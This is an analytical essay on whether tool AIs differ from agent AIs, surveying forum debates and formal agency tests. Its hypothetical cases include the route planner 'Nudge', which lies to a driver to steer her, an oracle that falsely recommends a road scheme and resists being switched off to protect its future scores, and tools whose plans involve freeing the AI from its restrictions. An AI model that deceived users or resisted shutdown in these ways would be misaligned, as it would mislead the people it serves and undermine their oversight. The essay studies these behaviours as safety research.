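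It is also difficult to test whether the tool summarizes plans accurately. People can't pick the most accurate of several summaries if they don't understand the plan. They could train the tool on small problems, but that wouldn't guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect humanity's whole future.

This is a strong argument that tools can be dangerous, and it applies to Atlas as well as Nudge. A summary can omit a disastrous side effect just because nobody told the program to mention such effects. But the argument doesn't show that the tool is an agent, since a wrong map can also lead someone over a cliff without being an agent.

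Armstrong's other main point is that a tool's plans have to be acceptable to the people who read them. Suppose a plan is to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then everyone else, one at a time. An agent could start carrying it out, but a tool that proposed it would achieve nothing, because people would become suspicious after a death or two and stop. So a tool could only offer plans that people wouldn't stop partway through. Armstrong expects these to be plans that nobody wants to stop until it's too late.

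This assumes that P takes account of how people will react. A participant in the discussion points this out and adds that taking account of reactions could also make the plans more reasonable, since a plan that people would refuse to carry out gets a low score. If the tool instead predicts what would happen if people carried out the whole plan, it may well put the murders at the top of its list. People would then read the list and refuse, just as the driver refuses A half of the time. Armstrong's point therefore applies to systems like Nudge but not to systems like Atlas.

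He also points out that any plan can make use of the superintelligent machine that produced it. Good plans will therefore tend to involve people constantly returning to the machine for advice, or freeing it from its restrictions. He says that even if the AI has no preferences, its plans will tend to involve using it in certain ways.

This does apply to systems like Atlas, and it makes instrumental convergence relevant to tools. If someone asks for the plan that makes the most paperclips, the best plan probably involves acquiring steel and keeping useful machines switched on. The tool needn't have a preference about whether anyone follows the plan, but people who follow it without understanding it will seize the steel themselves.

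Armstrong concludes that a tool is slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much".

### Similar parts inside

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, gives the best defence of step 1. He argues that a tool and an agent would be much more alike on the inside than on the outside. Both would need a model of the world, some understanding of what the user wants, and a way to find good plans. He therefore thinks that tools would also need people who know how to make agents safe, and that their skills would probably transfer.

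He also objects to the phrase "calculate which action would maximize P". A route planner doesn't normally check every route. It can check only the promising ones and accept a route that may be slightly longer than the best. What it reports depends on the method as well as on P. On harder problems the choice of method matters more, and finding a good answer may take original research. Mathematicians and programmers spent about 30 years working out how to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. To do better than people at problems like this, a tool would have to invent new methods and write its own programs.

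The tool then has to explain its result. The chess computer Deep Blue might tell you that you will lose unless you move a pawn, but its reason would be a search through billions of possible sequences of moves, too many for a person to follow. If designers require plans that people can understand, the tool has to predict what people will understand. In Yudkowsky's more formal version, the tool models the user and chooses the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to reality, so it is choosing an output for its effect on a person.

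He borrows an example of this going wrong from another forum member. A man asks a tool how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The tool answers that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

A route planner could fail in a similar way. Suppose it scores each message it could give a driver only by whether the journey takes as long as predicted. If it recommends route A and predicts 30 minutes, it will be right half the time. If it recommends route B and predicts 40 minutes, it will be right nine times in ten. But it could also falsely tell the driver that both routes are closed and that her usual road will take 60 minutes. If she believes this, she'll take her usual road, and the prediction will be right every time.

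In the discussion that followed, Karnofsky proposed a way to prevent this, using AIXI, the ideal reward-maximizing agent, as his example. A program would compute AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form, and answer questions about its effects. The printing and answering would follow fixed procedures that no utility function controlled. People would adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and only then carry out the plan by other means.

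Yudkowsky answered that AIXI was a bad basis for such a tool. It predicts only its own sensory data, and its internal models could represent the world in terms of atoms, giant moving paperclips or anything else that gives the right predictions, so no simple procedure could translate them. Even describing "the effects" of a plan means selecting the ones people care about. Two plans might both get his grandmother out of a burning house, but only one might save her music collection. A tool that doesn't account for the music's importance might describe the two plans identically.

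Karnofsky replied that ordinary software deals with smaller versions of these problems all the time. Google Maps doesn't work the way he thinks, and he couldn't follow its calculations, but he can read its route map. Yudkowsky objected that Google Maps is nowhere near as complex as a human brain. Even the winning entry in Netflix's competition for film recommendations combined 107 algorithms, so it is hard to see why it recommends any particular film.

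Yudkowsky is probably right that explanation becomes harder as systems become more capable, and that printing results in a fixed way won't always be enough. A capable tool may therefore have to choose its words for their effects on the reader. But what it tells the reader depends on which effects it scores. A program that scores how accurately the driver understands route A wouldn't score higher by telling her that it takes 20 minutes. Nudge would, because it scores her journey. Systems with similar parts can also have different purposes and behave differently, just as a printing press can print both novels and banknotes.

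Yudkowsky calls the instruction to make suggestions without doing anything "just more English". That's a fair criticism of the definition of a tool, because Atlas and Nudge both make suggestions and leave the driving to someone else.

### Whether the score is one more parameter

Someone who thinks tools and agents are the same can accept everything about Atlas and Nudge and reply that what a program scores is just another setting. This is literally true. We can write one program with a dial w that runs from 0 to 1:

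Score = (1 − w) × (minutes the route takes) + w × (expected minutes of the journey after the report)

The program picks the report with the lowest score. At w = 0 it is Atlas, and at w = 1 it is Nudge. For the three reports in the example, the scores are:

- Recommend A honestly: 30 + 15w
- Recommend B honestly: 40 + 2w
- Recommend A and claim that it takes 20 minutes: 30 + 1.5w

If the program can only report honestly, it recommends A until w reaches about 0.77 and B after that. So the programs range smoothly from Atlas to Nudge, and most give the same advice as Atlas.

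If the program can choose what to tell the driver, though, lying has the lowest score whenever w is even slightly above zero, so she doesn't get the truth about A. When w is exactly zero, lying and honestly recommending A tie, and the score gives the program no reason to prefer either. Karnofsky therefore needs both a harmless score and a fixed reporting procedure to ensure that the driver gets the truth.

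In a real program, a small penalty for false statements could outweigh a small w, so the change might not come exactly at zero. But some value of w would still separate programs that tell her the truth from programs that don't. A small change in a parameter can make an important difference, just as a small change in temperature can determine whether a lake will hold a skater's weight.

Step 5 also treats too much as a setting. A general-purpose computer can run any program, and the program is a file that someone loads into it. If that file counts as a setting, then any two programs that run on the same computer, such as a chess program and a payroll program, are the same kind of system. We would then learn nothing specific about tools and agents by classing them together. If only some settings count, a defender of the argument has to explain why the choice between scoring the route and scoring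 the report is one of them.

The argument for identity shows that engineers could build tools and agents from the same parts, and that no special component makes a system an agent. It doesn't show that the difference is unimportant. Whether to call it a difference in kind is partly a choice about words, but the driver has good reason to want to know which program she has.

The difference may be hard to see from outside. If she accepted every recommendation, Nudge would, like Atlas, give A 30 minutes and B 40, and report A. Its advice would differ from Atlas's only once she became choosier.

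### Oracles and lasting goals

An oracle is the kind of system most similar to a tool, and people often treat the two as the same thing. Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI*. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle by its outputs, as an AI that acts only by answering questions, so Atlas and Nudge both qualify.

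Karnofsky thought people had something narrower in mind than the tool he meant. Some imagined a hostile agent trapped in a box, and others imagined an AI carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. The tool he meant is neither trapped nor motivated to help.

A critic in the discussion under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* doubts that there is room for a tool AI between specialised programs and oracles. The critic argues that a program that solves only one sort of problem is an ordinary specialised program, while one that solves problems in general must have the goal of finding the best answer, which makes it an oracle. Someone else in the discussion offers a simple counterexample, a function that takes a list of options with their utilities and returns the position of the option with the highest utility. It works whatever the options are, and it doesn't seem to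 have a goal. However, most of the intelligence goes into working out the utilities, and this function needs someone to supply them.

Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* summarises an argument that an oracle needs a goal even to answer questions. An oracle could believe many things, few of them correct, so it needs a method for selecting correct beliefs. According to the argument, any such method is by definition a process with the goal of selecting them.

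In this sense Atlas has a goal too. But a system can make a belief and the world match in two ways. It can change the belief, as Atlas does when a new traffic report arrives, or it can change the world, as the program did when it sent the driver down her usual road. Only the second way requires the system to affect anything outside itself.

Tallinn asked what an oracle would do with a very hard question, such as whether a certain program will ever stop running. An oracle that prefers futures in which it has found the answer would have a reason to get more computers, but a system that works for an hour on the machine it has and then reports that it found no answer would not.

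A participant in the discussion of *Tools versus agents* suggests that oracles and tools differ in how long their goals last. On this view, an oracle has the goal of being good at answering questions in general, while a tool deals only with its current question.

Suppose a city asks which of two road schemes would shorten journeys more. Scheme X would, but scheme Y would make the traffic almost the same every day. A system designed only to get this answer right would answer X. An oracle designed to give as many correct answers as possible might answer differently. Suppose it predicts that it will be asked 1,000 more questions about traffic, and that it would get 90% of them right if the city built X and 99% if the city built Y. By falsely recommending Y, it would get this question wrong but about 90 more of the later ones right.

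This oracle also has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't answer questions while it is off. Survival and resources become useful when a system cares about the future, has a long horizon, and produces outputs that affect what it can do later. This oracle meets all three conditions. Nudge cares about the future only until the driver arrives, so it would gain little from surviving beyond that. A system that scores the effects of its outputs is an agent in the strict sense, but it has little reason to protect itself unless its goal is a lasting one.

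Another participant in that discussion describes a system that fits neither label well. It receives some axioms and a mathematical statement, and tries to prove or disprove the statement as quickly as possible. It has access to its own code and can write and run programs on a virtual computer, but it has no information about the outside world. After each problem, its operators restore it to its original state. The participant calls it an agent because it has a utility function that rewards speed. Someone replies that it sounds more like a tool because it has no goal until a problem arrives. Both descriptions are accurate. Under either one, the system looks safe because its goal ends with the problem and it has so little information.

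### Feedback

Karnofsky's tool also takes its data D as fixed. Some people had objected that collecting data is itself an action, and that a system could do harm to learn more. He answered that the tool could work with the data it has. If more data would help, it could report what it would collect and why, and people would decide whether to collect it.

Many useful programs don't work like that. Suppose Atlas learns traffic speeds from the phones of drivers who follow its advice. If it sends a thousand people down route A, the road fills up, and the next morning it recommends route B. Its reports now affect its later inputs, which is part of what Franklin and Graesser require of an autonomous agent. But this feedback alone doesn't turn Atlas into Nudge, because Atlas still doesn't choose a report for the sake of its effect on traffic. It adjusts to traffic it has caused just as it would to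 traffic caused by a burst water main.

Feedback to the developers might influence which route Atlas recommends. Suppose they try slightly different versions of Atlas each week and keep whichever gets drivers to their destinations soonest. If journeys average 45 minutes with versions that recommend route A and 42 minutes with versions that recommend route B, the developers will tend to keep versions that recommend B. If some versions exaggerate how fast A is, those will do even better.

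After enough weeks, the program behaves like Nudge. Nobody decided that it should score its own reports, and it may contain no model of the driver. It may just have picked up habits that work, like the vacuum cleaner's simple rule. Whether it counts as an agent in the strict sense depends on its internal workings, but the driver gets misleading advice either way. A team trying to build a tool could therefore end up with something that behaves like an agent, without changing "display" to "execute".

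### Whose purpose the system serves

LessWrong's *Tool AI* defines a tool partly as something its creators build to use, whereas an agent has goal-seeking behaviour of its own. The 2012 forum thread already contained the objection that this distinction fails for machines, because programmers give both tools and agents their goals.

It doesn't work well for people either. A taxi driver is still an agent while he takes passengers wherever they ask to go. He accepts their purposes for his own reasons, such as earning a living, but he'd be just as much an agent if he drove them only to help.

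A tool also doesn't become an agent by serving the purposes of someone other than its user. A chain of cafés might pay the makers of Atlas to favor roads that pass its branches. Atlas would then score routes by cafés as well as minutes, and report the route with the best score. The driver would have good reason to complain, but Atlas still wouldn't be taking the effects of its reports into account.

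It matters more whether she can find out what P is and change it. Karnofsky's account of Google Maps relies on this, since the user can alter the settings and ask again before she acts. This protects her from the cafés as long as the program shows her that they affect the score. It helps less with Nudge, which already has the purpose she would choose, getting her there as soon as possible, and gives her false information to achieve it.

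## Formal tests that separate agents from other systems

A driver might have one of two route planners, Atlas or Nudge, without being able to see inside it. Atlas reports the route that takes the least time, while Nudge picks whichever report will get her to her destination soonest. To try to find out which she has, she could guess the program's goal, work out what advice a program with that goal would give, and compare it with the advice she gets.

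The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we understand people and many other things by taking what he called the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and predict its behaviour by asking what such an agent would do next. Anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict this way is an "intentional system". Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains that it makes no difference whether the system "really" has beliefs, and that good chess computers count as intentional systems.

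Dennett often used a chess computer as his example. A physicist could in principle predict its next move by following the electricity through its circuits, which is the physical stance. A programmer could predict the move by working through its program, which is the design stance. An opponent at the board has no time for either, so she assumes the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and looks for its best move.

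In an essay for Philosophy Now, Dennett also applies the stance to a thermostat, which "wants" a certain temperature and keeps updating its "belief" about how warm the room is. This seems too generous, because we can predict a thermostat just as well from its one rule. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett explains that a goal can show what different behaviors have in common. An animal seeks food in many ways, triggered by different things it senses, and the goal of getting food connects them in a way that a description of its nerves and muscles wouldn't. A simple thermostat has only one way of warming a room, so it has no different behaviors for a goal to connect.

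Since 2018, AI researchers have tried to make this kind of test exact.

### Comparing devices with agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. A device, in their sense, is a rule that says what a system does next, given what it has taken in and done so far. An agent is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually picks the best action for that goal. An observer then does the following:

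1. List some possible devices and some possible goals. Give each a weight for how plausible it is before watching, so that the weights in each list add up to 1.
2. For every entry, work out how probable it makes the behaviour that the system in fact shows.
3. Average these probabilities within each list, using the weights. Call the results D for devices and G for goals.
4. If the observer began by thinking that "device" and "agent" were equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is G / (G + D).

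Suppose a machine on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and 16 cells are marked. It moves right ten times and arrives at one of them. If it were moving at random, the probability of those ten moves would be 0.25^10, or about 0.00000095. If it were heading for one of the 16 cells, each equally likely, and made the correct move 80% of the time, the probability would be about 0.8^10/16, or 0.0067. The other 15 cells add almost nothing if they lie in other directions. The ten moves are therefore about 7,000 times more probable if the machine is heading for a marked cell than if it is moving at random.

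But another device always moves right, so it is certain to produce the ten moves. Even if the observer gives this device a weight of only 0.01, it adds 0.01 to D, which is more than 0.0067. The probability that the machine is an agent is then about 40%.

Now suppose a wall blocks the way, so that the shortest route takes 12 moves, including one up and one down, and the machine takes that route. The device that always moves right would have pushed against the wall forever, which rules it out. The 12 moves have a probability of about 0.00000006 under random motion and 0.8^12/16, or about 0.0043, under "heading for a cell". On this run alone, the odds are about 73,000 to one that the machine is an agent.

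After the event, someone could describe a device that moves right except at this particular wall. But there are so many such devices that the observer could have given each only a tiny weight beforehand. Every new wall would also lengthen the device's rule, while the goal would stay the same.

Orseau and colleagues ran the calculation on a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. They modelled a device as a system that chooses each move based on its previous move and whatever is in front of it. The calculation classified a system that ran in circles as a device, with odds of over 200 million to one. It classified one that went straight to a balloon as an agent, with odds of about 940 to one. Another system took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the odds that it was an agent were higher, at about 98,000 to one, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

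One system headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. If the observer assumed that an agent never changes its goal, describing the system as a device explained this better than describing it as an agent. If the observer allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent description was much better. So the classification depended on which kinds of agent the observer had considered.

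The result also depends on the list of devices. Suppose the list includes every possible computer program, with more weight for shorter ones. Some of these programs are planners that work out how to achieve a given goal, so every agent is also on the list as a device, with a description longer by at most a fixed amount. The odds in favour of "agent" can then never rise above a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting programs by their running time as well as their length, which greatly reduces this problem.

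### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues against tests that look only at what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a water pipe. Assuming the rock wants to stop the water predicts what it will do, but nobody thinks the rock is trying to stop it.

"Discovering Agents" defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock in a pipe doesn't meet this definition, because the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to make the most profit does meet it, because the firm would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

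Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

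If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3, so it should go right. To test whether the mouse is an agent, we change how its world works and give it time to learn. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse should go left. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice now makes the mouse slide the wrong way 75% of the time, it should also try to go left, because it will probably slide right.

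It isn't enough that the mouse responds to these changes, because something could respond to a change for reasons unrelated to its own actions. Kenton and colleagues therefore add two checks:

- **Cut the action off from its effects.** If the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it does, and it knows this, an agent should stop responding to where the cheese is.
- **Cut a possible goal off from what it leads to.** If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it will stop responding to changes in the ice. So it values its position only as a means. It responds to the chance of cheese even though nothing further depends on it, so it values cheese for its own sake.

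The second check uses experiments to tell final values from instrumental ones. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the agents in a system and what each one values, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. For example, it assumes that agents always choose the best policy available and adjust to every change the experimenter makes.

They also apply the method to programs that recommend content. A recommender rewarded for clicks might push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. But suppose developers built that model from records of how past users behaved. If those users had reacted to content differently, the model and the recommendations would also have been different. The recommender may therefore still be adapting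 to its influence on people, much as Nudge does.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The test in *Discovering Agents* only gives a yes or no. Two of the people who worked on it, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, later helped to develop a score. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea that we can credit a system with a goal as far as the goal helps to predict its behaviour. Their procedure is roughly this:

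1. Choose a goal, written as a utility function, and the decisions to examine.
2. For each level of success at that goal, from the worst possible to the best, describe the most random behaviour that reaches it. Randomness keeps out any further assumptions about how the system works.
3. Find the level whose description best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract how well blind guessing would have predicted it.

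For a single decision with k options, the score is:

Score = the highest average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/k)]

The average covers everything the system does, and for several decisions we add the scores up.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, there is no ice, and the mouse can smell where the cheese is. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is that it does so with probability 0.8.

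- Prediction based on the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- Blind guessing: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- Score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. If the system's actions can't affect the goal, the score is 0.

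A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. This makes sense because avoiding the cheese every time is no more likely to be an accident than finding it every time. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

The score was tested on a simulated walker that has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As the goal grew from one square to four, the score of the best possible walker fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When a computer searched for the utility function that best predicted the walker's behavior, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The walker always went to the nearest part of the goal, so a utility function with a narrower goal predicted its behavior well.

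### A thermostat, a route planner and a chess program

The three tests often disagree, even about simple systems. The score in the table's last column leaves out the negative sign for systems that do the opposite of what a goal requires.

| System | Does a goal explain it better than a device? | Does it adapt when its actions have different effects? | How well does a goal predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
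| Thermostat | About even | No, unless we include its designers | 0.69 for each decision, the maximum |
| Atlas | Yes, if devices are simple tables | No | Well for showing the fastest route, less well for shortening the journey |
| Chess program that looks ahead | Yes, if devices are simple tables | Yes, if it can learn of the change | Very well for winning |
| Chess network that doesn't look ahead | Yes, if devices are simple tables | No, unless we include its training | Very well for winning, if it plays well |

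Orseau and colleagues think a thermostat is a borderline case between an agent and a device. The rule "heat the room when it's colder than the dial" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the temperature on the dial", so neither description is clearly better.

Kenton and colleagues imagine turning a thermostat's heater into a cooler. The thermostat would still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

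The score doesn't detect this failure. In a room that is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, a working thermostat always sends the better of its two signals and scores 0.69. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat always sends the worse signal, but its score is still 0.69. With the negative sign, the score would at least show that something had gone wrong.

"Atlas shows the fastest route" is a short description, while a table of the route to show for every possible traffic report would be enormous. So Atlas looks like an agent if the test compares that description only with tables. But a short route-finding program would also explain what Atlas does, and the comparison is much closer if the test includes such programs.

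The changed-effects test separates the two planners. If road works slow down route A, both programs may change their advice. Now suppose the screen breaks, so the driver always takes her usual road, and both programs have this information. Every report Nudge could make now leads to the same journey, so the traffic on route A no longer affects what it reports. Atlas still sends the fastest route to the blank screen. Its response to traffic never depended on its report having any effect, so Nudge is an agent on this test and Atlas isn't.

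This result assumes that we treat the traffic and the driver's habits as part of how the world works. If we instead treat them as ordinary inputs to a program whose policy never changes, neither planner adapts its policy. MacDermott and colleagues make this criticism more generally, arguing that the causal test needs someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms" but *Discovering Agents* doesn't say what makes a variable a mechanism. They show that the procedure finds an agent in one version of the mouse example and none in another, although the two describe essentially the same situation.

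The score avoids the labels but depends on which goal we measure. Suppose the driver chooses between two routes each day, and both programs can only report honestly. On 80% of days the fastest route is also the one whose recommendation gets her there soonest, and the same number of minutes is at stake every day. Nudge scores 0.69 and Atlas 0.19 for the goal of getting her there soonest, and the scores are reversed for the goal of naming the fastest route. Each planner is as goal-directed as possible towards one of these goals, so the useful question is which goal a planner is directed towards.

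A chess program has perhaps 30 legal moves at each turn. If a game lasts 40 turns and the program always finds the only best move, its score for the goal of winning is 40 × ln 30, or about 136. A thermostat's on-off signal can provide much less evidence of a goal.

To test whether the program adapts, we could change the rules so that whoever gets checkmated wins. If an engineer also edits the copy of the rules that the program uses to look ahead, it will start leaving its king open to attack. Otherwise, it will go on playing normal chess because it has no information about the change. A person who hadn't heard about the new rule would do the same, so this doesn't rule out the program being an agent.

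Some programs don't look ahead. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contained a neural network that could play at a high level just by reacting to the position on the board. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of this network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. So the network looks like an agent from the outside. But a chess network of the same sort would keep defending its king until somebody retrained it. Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by reward are like this, and that the training process adapts even though the finished policy doesn't.

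People disagree about whether the network is an agent because they mean different things by the word. Its opponent only needs to predict what it will do, and treating it as an agent helps her do that. Someone who wants to know whether it will keep trying to win under new rules needs the changed-effects test, which is also the closest to the strict sense of "agent".

### Testing language models

Language models are in some ways easier to test than AlphaGo's network. Both finish training before people use them, but language models can read. So a researcher can tell a language agent that the command for saving a file now deletes it, and see whether the agent stops using that command. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test for the same reason.

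Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition was close to a test of this kind because it varied what a model's work would lead to. The models wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly, so there was no sign that they were writing to bring those outcomes about.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns against scoring a language model by the text it produces. If we allow any utility function over a system's own actions, every system that isn't random gets the maximum score, much as we can give a rock a utility function. The score has to be based on something the text affects, such as whether a customer gets her refund.

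Failure is also hard to interpret, because an agent may pursue a goal but keep missing it for lack of ability, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. The researchers therefore checked a language-model agent's abilities before altering its surroundings and giving it tasks with more than one goal. The agent coped with changes that left a task equally hard and with tasks that involved instrumental goals, but things that looked like goals and were irrelevant to the task affected its behaviour. They also examined the model's internal activity for information about its goal, before and after it reasoned.

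A distraction like this counts against the idea that the agent has one fixed goal, but it isn't strong evidence against agency, since people walking to the post office also get distracted by shop windows.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition for AI systems in general, under the name "functional agency". The paper bases functional agency on what a system does and leaves aside whether it has experiences, so researchers can test language models without first settling whether they are conscious.

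### Where one system ends

Before applying any of these tests, we have to decide which system we are testing. Suppose a program buys and sells shares to make money, and uses a calculator to add up its costs. The calculator shows the same total whatever the program does with that total, so it is a tool when tested on its own. The whole program, including the calculator, would trade differently if its trades had different effects on the market, so it is an agent.

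The calculator and the program are different systems, so there is no contradiction. A car can turn a corner even though its engine alone can't. But the calculator example shows that a system whose parts are tools isn't necessarily a tool.

It is easy to draw the boundary of the system being tested in the wrong place. Atlas's developers choose each week's version by how soon drivers arrive. If drivers became more suspicious of unfamiliar roads, this week's version wouldn't change, but the developers would keep different versions, and in a few months Atlas would be recommending more familiar roads. Atlas and its developers together adapt to how drivers react, even if Atlas alone doesn't. Someone who tested only the app, on a single afternoon, would miss this.

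Kenton and colleagues find a similar problem in a common way of training AI systems. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another part, the actor, picks the action with the highest prediction. If a diagram of the system doesn't show that the actor also makes decisions, the critic's only goal appears to be accurate prediction and nothing appears to seek reward, although the system as a whole clearly does. We can correctly describe the system as two agents or, in less detail, as one agent that seeks reward.

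Their procedure sometimes identifies agents incorrectly. If a person and a robot are both trying to satisfy the person's wishes, it counts them as a single agent. The researchers regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it. The description might be reasonable for some purposes, as when we say that a company wants to expand, but it doesn't help predict what the robot will do when the person leaves the room.

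### Whether agency depends on a frame

The strongest objection to all these tests is that none of them measures a property of the system alone. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can call something an agent only relative to a "reference frame", a set of choices that the system itself doesn't determine. They argue that each of four conditions for being an agent, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, requires such a choice.

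- **A boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what she is doing with it, we might count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
- **Being the source of its actions.** A wall that falls over when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its fall. In a causal model, whether something counts as the source of an action depends on which variables the model includes.
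- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal "set the room to 20°" perfectly. To call this goal meaningless, we need some further principle, such as that a goal has to be useful for explaining what the system does.
- **Adaptation.** A program with a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, so in one sense it adapts. The rule itself never changes, so in another sense it doesn't.

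If an agent must meet all four conditions, and each condition depends on a choice, then whether a system is an agent also depends on those choices. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary. They present the argument as philosophical and leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to future work.

The four cases differ more than this suggests. The adaptation case mostly shows that "adaptation" can mean either a change in outputs or a change in the rule. Once we specify which we mean, the program either adapts or it doesn't. The boundary case shows that there are several systems we could ask about. Abel and colleagues accept that boundaries may be a special case, but say their argument doesn't rely on boundaries alone.

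The choice of variables is a more serious problem, which Kenton and colleagues raise themselves. If we leave the cheese out of the model, the mouse seems to want to be on the right-hand square for its own sake. We can correct this mistake by putting the cheese back in and moving it, since a model with fewer facts isn't always as good as one with more. The actor and critic are a better example of a result that really depends on how we describe the system, because both descriptions are accurate but one includes two agents and the other includes one.

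The case about goals is the hardest to answer because many different goals fit the same behaviour. The tests deal with this using sensible rules that somebody has to choose: favouring simple goals, ignoring goals about the system's own actions, or changing the system's environment to see which goal still fits.

Even if agency depends on a frame (the boundary, variables and goals we choose to consider), the distinction between agents and other systems can still make sense. Speed depends on a frame too. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train going at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, yet we can still tell fast from slow. The distinction between agents and other systems would be incoherent if people who chose the same frame could correctly give opposite answers. The formal tests rule this out because, once the frame is fixed,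 the answer depends on how the system behaves.

Evidence can also lead people with different frames to agree. Suppose two people watch the machine that moved right ten times, and one gives the device that always moves right a weight of 0.01 while the other gives it 0.001. After the ten moves, the first thinks there is a 40% chance that the machine is an agent, and the second thinks there is an 87% chance. When they then see the machine go around the wall, this rules out that device for both of them, and both put the odds that the machine is an agent at billions to one. However, no evidence would change the mind of someone who gave agents no weight at all.

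The comparison with speed is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between reference frames, but no such rules exist yet for agency.

Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside someone. On the other, it is more like having style or talent. Agency that depends on a frame doesn't fit either comparison very well. We have to make some choices before we can check for it, which we don't with a virus, but once we've made them, the answer isn't a matter of taste.

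The choices also don't seem arbitrary, since some frames serve a given purpose better than others. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by how well they help to predict or explain. The driver wants to know whether her planner will give her true information, so she needs a frame that includes how she reacts to that information. In that frame, Atlas and Nudge are clearly different. A frame that left out her reactions could make the two programs look the same, even though one of them would still report that a 30-minute route takes 20 minutes.

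## Whether AI can be kept in the form of a tool

A driver who wants the truth about her routes is better off with Atlas than with Nudge, but Atlas may not stay on the market. A rival firm could sell a program that both plans the route and drives the car, or Atlas's own developers could turn it into something like Nudge while trying to improve it. Even if tools and agents are different, people may be unable to build very capable tools, or unwilling to keep using them.

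In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern predicts that agents will displace tools, for two reasons. A tool is slower because people have to check its plans, and a system that can choose what to examine learns better than one that can't. The second reason would hold even if people could check plans instantly.

### The cost of waiting for people

As a tool gets faster, there is more to gain from removing the person who approves its plans, because she accounts for a larger share of the total time. Suppose a tool takes nine minutes to work out a plan and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing her would save a tenth of the time. If engineers then make the tool 90 times faster, it needs only six seconds. The whole process takes 66 seconds, and removing her would make it 11 times faster. In Gwern's example of share trading by computer, a person who accounts for half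 the delay limits any further gain in speed to a factor of two.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where players compete with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern adds that users want results more than advice, as a driver wants to reach her destination more than she wants directions.

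Chess suits this argument because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Someone who approves a holiday plan is also deciding what she wants, and a faster planner can't do that for her. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change. The pressure to remove people from decisions is strong where milliseconds matter, but much weaker for a decision like where to build a hospital, since a day's delay does much less harm than a mistake.

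### Choosing what to learn

Suppose a chemist knows that a substance melts between 0° and 100°, and wants the melting point to within 0.1°. If she has to plan all her tests in advance, she needs about 1,000, one for every tenth of a degree. If she can choose each test after seeing the last result, she can start at 50°, then try 25° or 75°, and keep halving the range, which takes only ten tests. Gwern cites a result of this form for a simple learning problem. The number of examples a program needs to get its error down to ε grows like log(1/ε) if the program chooses the examples itself, and like 1/ε if it doesn't.

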